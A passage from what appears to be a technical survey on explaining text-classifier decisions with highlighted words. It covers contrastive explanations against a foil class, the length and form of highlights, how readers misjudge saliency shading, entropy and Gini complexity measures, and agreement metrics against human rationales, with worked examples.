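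Asking readers whether a highlight is clear is therefore a weak test of whether they understand the decision. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven, who argued that people show understanding by answering new questions, and that repeating what they have heard isn't enough.

### From events to highlighted words

Most of the experiments on causes and illnesses measured which explanations people chose, rated highly or produced themselves. They rarely measured whether people understood the subject better afterwards, so even a strong preference for simple explanations wouldn't show that short highlights improve understanding. Some preferences don't apply to highlighted words at all. For example, Hilton and colleagues found that people considered ice on a road a better explanation of an accident if someone had put it there on purpose than if it came from a storm, but two words in a news article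 don't differ in this way.

At the time of the survey, Miller knew of no study that used these human preferences to select explanations for an AI system's decisions. More recent work has often adopted the criteria without testing them separately. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey on explaining language models, includes structural coherence and cognitive load among the factors that determine whether users can understand an explanation. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) cites Lombrozo's work as a reason to keep written explanations simple. In a test reported in that paper, 17 people were more satisfied with explanations written with the help of a tool than with ones developers wrote unaided. But the tool affected several qualities of the writing at once, so the result doesn't show that simplicity was responsible. The result also might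 not apply to highlighted words, because the test used sentences.

Evidence from studies of highlights is also limited. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that people labelled texts slightly more accurately with whole sentences highlighted than with scattered words, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Two highlights for one article

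In this invented news item, the classifier chooses Business, but the reader expected Sci/Tech:

> Shareholders sued a chipmaker on Monday, saying it hid a fault in its newest processor that later halved its profit.

Suppose that two highlights both pass the verification step:

- **Highlight A:** "shareholders", "profit"
- **Highlight B:** "fault in its newest processor that later halved its profit"

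| Criterion | Better highlight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A | "Newest processor" in B supports Sci/Tech |
| Abnormality | A | Both words are unusual in Sci/Tech articles |
| Simplicity | A | It has two words, and B has ten |
| Matching the text's complexity | B | The article is about both technology and money |
| Coherence | B | It connects the fault with the lost profit |
| Relevance to what the reader knows | B | "Profit" alone adds little to the label "Business", but "halved" is new information |
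| Attributed intent | Neither | A could suggest that the classifier ignored the processor, and B that it counted the processor as evidence for Business |

Abnormality is easy to misapply here. The reader is asking why the classifier chose Business, and the processor fault is a poor answer because it is an ordinary subject for a Sci/Tech article. It would be a good explanation of why the company lost money, since it is the most unusual event in the story.

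Brevity and coherence conflict. Highlight A is quick to read, but the reader has to work out how its two words are connected. Highlight B makes the connection clear by including five words about the processor fault, but some of them favour the foil. A has fewer words but is not necessarily simpler, because B could count as a single reason, that a fault reduced the company's profit.

A third highlight, "shareholders sued" and "halved its profit", avoids most of these problems. It has five words in two readable phrases, is more specific than A, and leaves out the processor. Contrast should count most here because the reader has a clear foil in mind and the supporting experiment involved classification. The third highlight would still have to pass the tests on the classifier. If deleting "chipmaker" changed the decision and deleting both highlighted phrases did not, it would be easy to understand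 but would give the wrong reason.

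## Selecting evidence for one class rather than another

The 20 words of the chipmaker story allow over a million highlights. Many would lead the classifier to predict Business, so passing the check in predict-select-verify doesn't make a highlight informative. Jacovi and Goldberg narrow the choice by looking for words that explain why the classifier chose one class rather than a particular foil.

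### Starting from the case for the foil

The procedure starts with what the reader believes. Suppose the classifier labeled the chipmaker story Business and the reader expected Sci/Tech (the outputs are invented).

1. **Name the foil.** The reader chooses Sci/Tech.
2. **Mark the words that seem to support it.** The reader marks "fault in its newest processor".
3. **Run the classifier on those words alone.** If the answer isn't Sci/Tech, the procedure stops. The reader has learned that the classifier doesn't treat these words as evidence for Sci/Tech.
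4. **Find the smallest addition that brings back the original label.** If the answer is Sci/Tech, a search adds other words from the story until the answer is Business again. Adding "profit" might be enough.

Let c be the label that the classifier gave the full text, h the words that the reader marked, Δ the added words and m the classifier's answer. The final highlight is:

h_c = the shortest h + Δ for which Δ is not empty and m(h + Δ) = c

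The reader would see "fault in its newest processor" in one colour and "profit" in another. An ordinary highlight might also have marked "profit", but it wouldn't have shown that the classifier counted the first phrase towards Sci/Tech and that "profit" outweighed it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an automatic version, which treats each of the other classes in turn as the foil. It can replace the reader's marks with the longest highlight for which the classifier predicts the foil.

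### The Siemens story

One of their examples is a news story about a software flaw in Siemens mobile phones that might hurt the company's earnings. The correct label was Business, but a classifier built on BERT chose Sci/Tech. With Business as the foil, the automatic version showed that the classifier would have been right if it had read the article without its title. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title was enough to change the answer to Sci/Tech. ("Cell" is part of "Cellphone", which BERT splits into pieces.)

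Someone disputing the label can't claim that the classifier misread the body of the article, because it labels the body Business, but they can object that "Users" shouldn't outweigh a paragraph about earnings. A developer learns that the error comes from the title and can check whether titles have too much influence in general. A reader who wanted advice and doesn't know the right label has a reason to trust the classifier's label less, because it depends on a single ordinary word.

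The word "Siemens" is particularly odd because the body already begins with it. A second mention adds almost no information, so the two classes may have been nearly tied. The procedure compares only labels, so it can't confirm this.

Jacovi and Goldberg offer these cases as illustrations. All their examples are classifier errors on one news dataset, with the correct label as the foil, and they didn't test whether readers found the highlights useful.

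The definition of the automatic version also has a weakness. If h really is the longest highlight that gives Business, adding any omitted word makes it longer and so must change the label, even if the word is "and". Restricting h to a continuous passage reduces this problem, because only the words right next to the passage are then certain to change the label.

The restriction also makes the search practical. The Siemens story has 42 words, ten of them in the title. A brute-force search that started from the full text and removed more and more words would try almost 600 million combinations before it reached any that omitted ten. The story has only 903 continuous passages. Searching for the addition takes much less computation as long as the addition is short. If a reader had marked five words of the story, the search would have 37 single words to try, then 666 pairs, then 7,770 sets of three.

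### Scoring each word against the foil

A score for each word can show whether an addition tipped a close decision or reversed a clear one. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, mask a word and measure how the balance between the two classes shifts. If p is a class's probability before masking and q its probability afterwards, then:

contrast score = p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)) − q(fact) / (q(fact) + q(foil))

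With invented figures for another article:

| Input | Business | Sci/Tech | Business share of the two | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | |
| Without "profit" | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Without "chipmaker" | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Masking "chipmaker" lowers the probability of Business by 0.12, so the word would count as evidence in an ordinary deletion test. But masking it also lowers the probability of Sci/Tech in the same proportion, so the word doesn't help explain why the classifier preferred Business to Sci/Tech.

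The full method works inside the network, where the classifier turns the text into a vector v and scores each class by multiplying v by that class's weights. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives a direction u, and the classifier scores the fact higher exactly when u · v is positive. Projecting v onto u removes everything that affects the two scores equally. The contrast score depends only on u · v, which the projection leaves unchanged, so a developer who has only the class probabilities can still rank words by this score.

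Jacovi and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that read short biographies and chose among 27 professions. They masked names and pronouns, which can reveal gender. When the classifier had chosen "paralegal", masking lowered its preference for that label over "attorney" by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points over "accountant" and only 0.02 over "composer". About 90% of the paralegals in the data were women, so the classifier was using gender as a spurious cue, but mainly to separate two similar jobs, and a developer who chose "composer" as the foil would have missed it.

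They also explained errors in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of the contrastive highlights usually matched the highlight computed without a foil. An ordinary highlight may therefore already show why the model chose one class over a particular alternative, but not which alternative.

### Editing the text until the label changes

A highlight can only mark words that are present, but a classifier may have rejected the foil because something is missing. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) rewrite the text instead. Their method blanks out the words the classifier is most sensitive to, and a language model trained for the purpose fills the gaps with text suited to the foil. The method then searches for the smallest rewrite that makes the classifier predict the foil.

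The method changed the label of every film review tested by altering about 17% of the words, and of 99% of newsgroup messages by altering about 26%. Editing one review took about 15 seconds. In one favourable review, the only edit replaced the rating "7/10" with "4/10", and the classifier switched to "negative" although the rest was full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of a review, and found that these edits removed or inserted ratings far more often than the frequency of ratings would predict. A rating is good evidence of what a reviewer thinks, but a classifier is faulty if a rating overrides everything else in the review.

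Small edits may differ from the ones a person would make. On 76 reviews that people had also rewritten to reverse the sentiment, the method changed only about 30% of the original words that people changed. The words it replaces could serve as a highlight, but so might several quite different sets of words.

### Tests with people

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, tested whether contrast helps people predict the output of GPT-2, a model that chooses the next word of a text. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary highlights tend to mark the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little more than the "-ing". The contrastive highlight marked "dog" when explaining why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative was "walking".

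In the study, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. GPT-2 was wrong in half the cases, so always picking the correct word would have matched its choice only half the time. The students gave 4,000 answers in total.

| Highlight | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
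| Gradient × input, with a foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Deletion | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Deletion, with a foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Contrast improved the guesses by about 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual limit for significance. It had a larger effect on how often students called the highlight useful. It isn't clear where the improvement came from. In Yin and Neubig's statistical model, it appeared in the cases where GPT-2 was right, with no significant effect where GPT-2 was wrong, but the raw percentages rose mostly where it was wrong. The test also suited contrastive highlights unusually well, because both words were on the screen and the foil was always the alternative the student was considering.

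*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) reported a less favourable result for text classifiers. People marked the words in 100 biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, or a nurse rather than a physician. They marked four words on average when given a second occupation to contrast with the first, and eight when not. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no second occupation, presumably because physicians have one too. But the models' contrastive highlights agreed with people's marks no better than their ordinary highlights did.

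This doesn't contradict Yin and Neubig, because Eberle and colleagues measured agreement, not whether anyone understood the model better. Their more practical finding is that adding a foil often barely changes the highlight. On film reviews with only two labels, contrastive and ordinary highlights were almost identical, probably because the other label already acts as the foil. Even with five occupations as labels, the two sets of word scores had a correlation of about 0.9 for RoBERTa, though only 0.4 to 0.6 for another model, T5. The scores differed more when RoBERTa was less certain of the label, so a contrastive highlight is most likely to be worth computing when the decision is close.

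In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters, most of them with advice from a simulated AI system. The explanations were written in sentences, and some contrasted the advice with the choice an untrained person would probably make. People who had read these contrastive explanations later got 47% right without help, compared with 39% for those who had read ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had advice. While the advice was available, though, people were no more accurate with contrastive explanations than with ordinary ones, and both groups followed wrong advice 58% of the time. One possible reason is that when the advice was wrong, the choice it was contrasted with was wrong too, so the comparison never pointed to the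 right answer.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that explain their actions. In one example, the full explanation of why an agent fetched its own staff card before getting coffee has six parts, while the explanation of why it didn't use a colleague's card has two. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations and trusted the system more after reading them, though greater trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. The study found no clear benefit from providing an explanation rather than none, and a full explanation was sometimes worse than none.

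The case for using contrastive highlights with text classifiers is therefore still weak. They can be shorter and more specific, but the best direct evidence that they help people predict a model's behavior comes from a different task, where the effect was small.

### Choosing the foil

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking the reader for the foil, which guarantees that the explanation addresses the right question. Buçinca and colleagues found a drawback to this approach. Participants who made a choice first and then read why the AI system's choice was better felt less competent and less in control than those given predicted foils, though they learned about as much. Participants given a random foil scored 41% on the later test, against 47% for those given a predicted one, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

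| Foil | Best suited to | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The class the reader expected | Disputing a decision | The reader has to commit to an answer first |
| The correct label | Debugging known errors | It is unknown for new texts |
| The second most probable class | Automatic explanations | The reader may have had another class in mind |
| The class people usually choose | Advice and teaching | It requires records of people's choices |

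Each highlight should be labeled with its foil, the class against which the predicted class is being compared. Otherwise, a reader who wonders why a story wasn't classified as World news may take the highlighted word "profit" as the answer, when it only explains why the story wasn't classified as Sci/Tech.

#### When there are many classes

A classifier that chooses among 27 professions has 26 possible foils for every decision, and 26 highlights are too many to read. When a question has no stated foil, Winikoff combines the reasons that apply to any plausible alternative. This is safe, but with enough alternatives the combined list approaches a full explanation.

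Another solution is to give likelier foils more weight. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method for image classifiers that does this by taking the gradient of the chosen class's probability instead of its raw score. If s is the raw score and p the probability of each class, the gradient works out as:

gradient of p(fact) = p(fact) × sum over all foils of p(foil) × (gradient of s(fact) − gradient of s(foil))

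The method weights each foil by its probability, so a close competitor dominates the result. It needs no list of foils, but the reader can't tell which comparison a given word belongs to.

Yin and Neubig instead group foils that have similar explanations. When GPT-2 predicted "he", for example, one group contained "she", "her" and "herself", because the model ruled them all out based on much the same context. A profession classifier could show one highlight for the other legal jobs and another for all non-legal jobs. *The Unheard Alternative*, a 2025 paper on speech models, compares only single pairs, marking the parts of a recording that led a translation model to choose the feminine Italian word "curiosa" over the masculine form.

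### When the added word is spurious or trivial

Contrasting classes removes words that support both equally, which should include many structural tokens. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a method for text classifiers, uses a related idea, comparing the network's internal activity on a text with its activity on texts from other classes. For a film review containing the phrase "more than enough charm to make it memorable", it gave its highest scores to "enough" and "charm", while a rival method ranked "to" first. Comparing the review with texts from its own class gave the worst results, which suggests that the contrast with other classes caused the improvement.

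A contrastive method can still select spurious cues, because it looks for whatever separates two classes in the training data. The pronouns that distinguished paralegals from attorneys scored highly for this reason. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a text about Ohio suing the retailer Best Buy, the word "sued" changes the classifier's answer from Business to Sci/Tech, although a lawsuit does not suggest technology. The word could be a spurious cue, or the classifier could have been so close to a tie that almost any word would have changed its answer.

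The brute-force search can help distinguish these cases if it tries every addition of the same length instead of stopping at the first success. For single words, this takes at most one run of the classifier per remaining word. If "sued" is the only remaining word that changes the answer, the replacement and corpus tests are worth running to check whether it is a spurious cue. If most of the remaining words change the answer, the choice of "sued" is arbitrary, and it would be more useful to tell the reader that the two classes were nearly tied.

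## How much text to highlight and in what form

Choosing a foil helps decide which words to highlight, but not how many, or whether to mark single words, phrases or whole sentences. Designers of select-predict models have mostly assumed that the shortest sufficient highlight is the easiest to understand. Psychology experiments showing that people prefer simple explanations give this some support, but those experiments didn't use highlights.

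### Testing whether shorter is better

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, using a select-predict model built from BERT. They trained five versions to highlight 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of a text, and applied each to 100 film reviews that the model had labelled correctly. Because people guess better when they see more words of any kind, the control was a set of random words at each length, in about as many separate pieces as the model's highlights.

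Workers saw only the selected words, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice. In total, 110 workers completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

With 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time with the model's highlights and 63% of the time with random words. The highlights did better than random words only when they covered more of the text. The table gives F1 scores for people's guesses, separately for negative and positive reviews.

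| Text shown | Negative, highlight | Negative, random | Positive, highlight | Positive, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the gains start to level off when around 40% of the text is highlighted, whereas most earlier studies of these reviews had highlighted 10% to 30%. The figures support this conclusion better for negative reviews than for positive ones, where the score was still rising at 50%.

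The two-point difference at 10% doesn't show that the highlights were worse than random words. The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.02), but that test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

Results from one dataset and one method are enough to refute the rule that the shortest highlight is always best, but not to establish 40% as a target. A better selector might find more informative words for the first 10%. Readers also usually see a highlight inside the full text, where the surrounding words supply missing context. Because the model had labelled every review correctly, the study doesn't test which length helps people notice the model's mistakes.

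### How a word loses its context

In one favourable review, a 20% highlight included "life-affirming" but not the "not" in front of it. The model correctly labelled the review "positive", but someone who saw only the highlight would agree with the label for a reason the reviewer had denied.

Shen and colleagues discourage such fragments with a gap penalty, like the one in Lei and colleagues' model, that increases with each switch between picked and unpicked words. In the middle of a sentence, "life-affirming" and "not life-affirming" receive the same penalty, while two separate words receive twice as much. When the length is fixed, adding a neighbouring word therefore results in a lower penalty than adding one from elsewhere. But the penalty is the same whether the neighbour is "not" or the word on the other side, so it favours phrases without ensuring that they are the right ones.

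Their selector also chooses words jointly, so each choice can depend on the others. The model's F1 on film reviews fell from 0.90 to 0.81 without the gap penalty, and to 0.83 without the joint choice. These figures measure the model's predictions, not whether people understood the highlights.

### Words, phrases or sentences

Zafar and colleagues argue for highlighting whole sentences. They want explanations to be "pithy and perspicuous", and scattered words often aren't, because they may repeat each other, lack context and force the reader to jump around the text.

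Scoring sentences also takes less computation than scoring words. SHAP, an attribution method, measures how much a word or sentence adds to the classifier's score across many combinations of the others. An average IMDB film review has 232 words, which allow 2²³² combinations, but only ten sentences, which allow 1,024.

Zafar and colleagues compared the SHAP scores of two BERT classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and agreed on 98% of film reviews. The top quarter of sentences was identical for both classifiers in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of words never was. Part of this gap arises because two or three sentences are much easier to match than 58 words. In Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences, the words were more stable.

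They also asked people to label texts with 10% of the content highlighted, and cut off any sentence that exceeded the limit. The task for the Wikipedia articles was to recognise promotional writing.

| Highlight | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time for 50 Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 38 minutes |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 34 minutes |

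The accuracy differences between highlighting words and highlighting sentences weren't significant, so reading time is a stronger reason than accuracy to highlight sentences. Highlighting 10% of the text marks about one sentence of a film review in one dataset, but about a dozen sentences of an article in the other.

However, highlighting whole sentences is less precise. When Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from film reviews, BERT's label changed after they removed 15% of the text on average, compared with 61% when they removed whole sentences. A highlighted sentence therefore contains many words that the classifier didn't need.

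Highlighting one continuous phrase instead of scattered words tends to raise sufficiency but lower comprehensiveness. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compared the two at equal length on four datasets, with both measures rescaled so that higher is better. On abstracts of medical trials, the best phrases scored 0.85 for sufficiency and 0.55 for comprehensiveness, while scattered words scored 0.43 and 0.80. The differences on the other datasets were smaller but mostly in the same direction. A phrase can be enough for the classifier's decision even when the rest of the text contains plenty of other evidence.

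Some tasks, such as checking a claim against a source, need highlights that connect different parts of the input. Sun describes highlights that pair words or phrases from those parts.

### Choosing a length for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras also let the length vary from text to text:

1. Rank the words with an attribution method.
2. Mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, recording each time how far the classifier's probabilities move from their original values.
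3. Keep the length that moves them furthest.

The best highlight is often shorter than the limit allows, because masking a word that supports another label can move the probabilities back toward their original values. On average, highlights shrank from 20% to 16% of the text for news and film-review sentences, and from 10% to 7% for medical abstracts. Masking in steps of 2% of the text made the search about seven times faster on long texts.

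The shorter highlights were usually somewhat less sufficient, which is unsurprising because the procedure scores only the effect of removing words and never tests the highlight alone.

For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed limit of 20% left only "incredibly" highlighted, which could equally introduce praise. The flexible method highlighted "incredibly dull", but its limit in this example was 40%, which partly explains the improvement. Chrysostomou and Aletras didn't test whether people understood the flexible highlights better.

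Later work hasn't produced a standard length either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that no single approach to rationales suits every task and model, and notes that people disagree about how long a rationale should be.

### How readers misjudge coloured words

Many tools colour every word instead of marking a few, with darker shades for higher attribution scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read these shades. They asked 50 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each of 150 sentences from English reviews had been to the model. The shades were random, so an analysis of the 7,500 ratings could separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words.

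Colour had the largest effect, as it should. But words with the same shade got different ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured box.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered.
- Words got lower ratings in longer sentences, and when other words in the sentence were darker.
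- Ratings rose as the session went on.

One worker gave a full stop highlighted in red only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Someone debugging a classifier could miss a real fault by reacting the same way.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with German sentences and again with real attribution scores. Of these distortions, only the effect of word length appeared in all three studies.

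They then tried two corrections. The first used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened them accordingly. This removed the drift over the session but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. The second showed each score as a bar, separate from the text, so that a long word no longer got more colour. This eliminated the effect of word length. Most other distortions remained under both corrections, including the tendency to judge a word by comparing it with the rest of its sentence.

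The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected similar ratings from 100 people for Wikipedia sentences. When the shades were random, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two form a phrase, while an unrelated dark neighbour made it seem less important. The pattern changed somewhat with real SHAP scores, but neighbours still affected the ratings. This is a good reason to give a phrase one shade instead of colouring its words separately.

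If every selected word is marked in the same way, readers don't have to compare shades, but a long word would still cover more of the page than a short one. Neither study tested this kind of marking.

### What entropy and the Gini index measure

Researchers often measure the simplicity of an explanation without asking any readers, by calculating how far the attribution scores concentrate on a few words. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) converts the size of each word's score into a share p of the total and defines complexity as the entropy of these shares:

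entropy = −(sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Entropy is 0 when one word has the entire score, and ln d when d words share it equally. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, divides entropy by its maximum so that it can be compared across texts of different lengths.

The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, rises as the scores become more concentrated. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, sorts the shares from smallest to largest and calculates:

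Gini = 1 − 2 × sum of pₖ × (d − k + 0.5) / d

Here k is a share's position in the sorted list. These are the results for some invented scores for a four-word review, "The acting is superb":

| "The" | "acting" | "is" | "superb" | Entropy | Entropy ÷ maximum | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
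| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The second and third rows have identical results, although one explanation is based mainly on "superb" and the other on "The". Neither measure depends on which words have the high scores, so neither can detect trivial words. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about images, where a few noisy pixels can get much the same score as the object. Both measures also rate "superb" alone above "acting" and "superb" together, though the pair shows what the reviewer liked.

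The maximum Gini index for a text of d words is 1 − 1/d. This is 0.75 for four words and nearly 1 for a long text, so comparing the raw indices of short and long texts is misleading.

For a plain highlight, entropy and the Gini index provide almost no information beyond a word count. If k of the d words are marked, each with an equal share, entropy is ln k and the Gini index is 1 − k/d, the proportion of words left unmarked.

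A low complexity score doesn't show that people understand the explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) says the entropy measure is convenient to compute but may not match how people think about complexity. An accurate explanation will also score poorly when the evidence is spread across a text, a limitation that *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes for images.

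Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared nine ways of training a BERT model to recognise offensive Portuguese comments. The version with the most concentrated scores had a Gini index of 0.989, but its highlights agreed least with human rationales, with an F1 of 0.322. Another version was almost as concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.979, and had an F1 of 0.745. In a small test with English posts, five people rated how clear and helpful highlights were, from 1 to 5. For one post, two gave the highlight a 4, two a 2 and one a 1. Entropy would give that highlight the same value for all five readers.

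Comparing published scores requires checking their definitions first. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) defines sparsity as the share of words that score at least 0.1, so lower is better as long as the value is above zero. Muscato and colleagues use a sparseness score for which higher is better.

### Short and long documents

For a single sentence or a short comment, a percentage is a poor guide because rounding can leave only one word. A better method is to start from the highest-scoring word and extend the highlight to the smallest phrase that keeps its meaning, including any negation. "Not life-affirming" and "incredibly dull", for example, are short enough to read at a glance.

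In a review of a few hundred words, highlighting two or three phrases is a reasonable start. The next step is to show the highlight alone to someone who hasn't read the review, and add phrases until they can guess the label and more text no longer helps. Each version of the highlight also has to pass the tests on the classifier.

Percentages also fail for long documents. The Wikipedia articles averaged about 2,600 words, so a 40% highlight would contain over 1,000. A practical alternative is to select a few sentences first, then mark the decisive phrases inside them. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that some methods select complete paragraphs, which could be the first step for very long documents. In Zafar and colleagues' tests, scoring sentences by deleting each one whole gave more consistent results from run to run than scoring words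 did. Ranking sentences by the sum of their word scores usually lost that advantage.

One plain colour is enough if the reader only needs to find the evidence. If the reader also needs to compare the strength of the evidence, bars are safer than shades. A short note can explain what the marks mean and how they relate to the label. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, most participants disliked word highlights, mainly because nothing connected the marked words to the system's reasoning.

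## Comparing highlights with the words people mark

An easy way to judge a highlight is to compare it with a human rationale for the same text. Once people have marked the words, a developer can score any number of explanation methods against those marks. However, the score depends on the annotators' instructions and on how much annotators agree with one another.

### How people come to mark words

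*HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of hate-speech posts, traces the use of human rationales to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko. In 2007 they had people highlight the text that supported their choice of label, then used these rationales to train a better sentiment classifier rather than to test explanations.

Instructions have varied a good deal since then. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, compared six datasets:

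| Texts | What the marks cover | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Every personal attack | 19% |
| Film reviews | Some of the evidence for the verdict | 11% |
| Film-review sentences | Strongly worded phrases, which a program picked from people's ratings of every phrase | 35% |
| Questions about a passage | The two to four sentences needed for the answer | 23% |
| Claims to check | One continuous extract | 24% |
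| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Every word relevant to whether the second sentence follows from the first | 25% |

These differences affect the scores. A highlight on a film review can lose points for including a genuine criticism that the annotator was not told to mark. A comment without a personal attack contains nothing to mark, so its correct human rationale is empty.

Who chose the label also matters. Brandl and Eberle used two sets of marks on film-review sentences. In one, about eight people per sentence each chose a label and then marked the words that supported it. In the other, two annotators received the correct label and marked the words that fitted it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) argues for the first arrangement, because people who justify someone else's label may not reveal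 how they would have decided.

### Three scores for one sentence

In an invented example, a classifier labels this ten-word review positive:

> The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb

A person marks four words, "acting is truly superb". An attribution method highlights "but", "truly" and "superb", so the two selections share two words.

**Token F1** combines precision, the share of highlighted words that the person marked (2/3), with recall, the share of the person's words that the highlight includes (2/4):

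token F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

**Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the number of words in both selections by the number in either:

IoU = 2 / 5 = 0.40

**Cohen's kappa** also counts the words that both left unmarked, and corrects for chance. The selections agree on seven of the ten words: two that both include and five that both omit. If the person and the method had picked four and three words at random, they would agree on a given word with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

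kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Two other highlights show what the correction achieves and what it misses:

| Highlight | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "but", "truly", "superb" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All ten words | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| "but", "acting", "is" | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

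Highlighting the entire sentence involves no selection, yet it gets the same token F1 and IoU as the original highlight. Only kappa gives it a lower score, which is partly why Brandl and Eberle preferred kappa to F1. But kappa counts every word equally, so its score doesn't reflect that the last highlight has replaced "truly superb" with "acting is".

Many papers report a stricter score called IoU F1, which counts a highlight as a match only if its IoU passes a threshold, usually 0.5. The original highlight, at 0.40, would count as a miss. A small improvement can therefore look large if it takes many highlights past the threshold.

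### How far people agree with each other

People differ considerably in which words they mark, even though human rationales are often called a gold standard. The table below includes Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement much as kappa does but works for any number of annotators.

| Texts | Annotators per text | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hate-speech posts (HateXplain) | 3 | Alpha | 0.49 |
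| Portuguese comments about politicians (HateBRXplain) | 2 | Alpha | 0.62 |
| Climate claims with Wikipedia evidence | 3 | Kappa | 0.36 |
| Sentence pairs (LiveNLI) | 10 or more | Alpha | 0.22 |
| Forced-labour news articles | 2 | IoU | 0.73 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI), marked again | 2 | IoU | 0.889 |

The two hate-speech figures come from Muscato and colleagues, and the figures for climate claims and forced labour come from Brandl and Eberle. Jiang and colleagues collected the LiveNLI dataset. The IoU figures aren't comparable with the others because IoU doesn't correct for chance.

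The climate claims show why people disagree. One claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given. One of the Wikipedia extracts offered as evidence mentions bears without specifying polar bears, so annotators have to decide whether it counts as evidence.

The 0.889 comes from *LITEX* (2025), a study of the reasons people give for labels. Its two annotators received the label and a written explanation, and only had to find the words that supported it, but their marks had overlap scores of 0.659 and 0.712 with the original ones. An explanation method that did as well as a careful person would therefore score only about 0.7 against the original marks.

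Training annotators makes them more consistent. In the first rounds of marking for *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, agreement between annotators was between 61% and 80%. It rose after further guidance sessions and a new round of marking. Such training is useful if the first marks were careless, but it may also teach people to follow a shared rule instead of marking what they noticed.

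#### Marks and reasons

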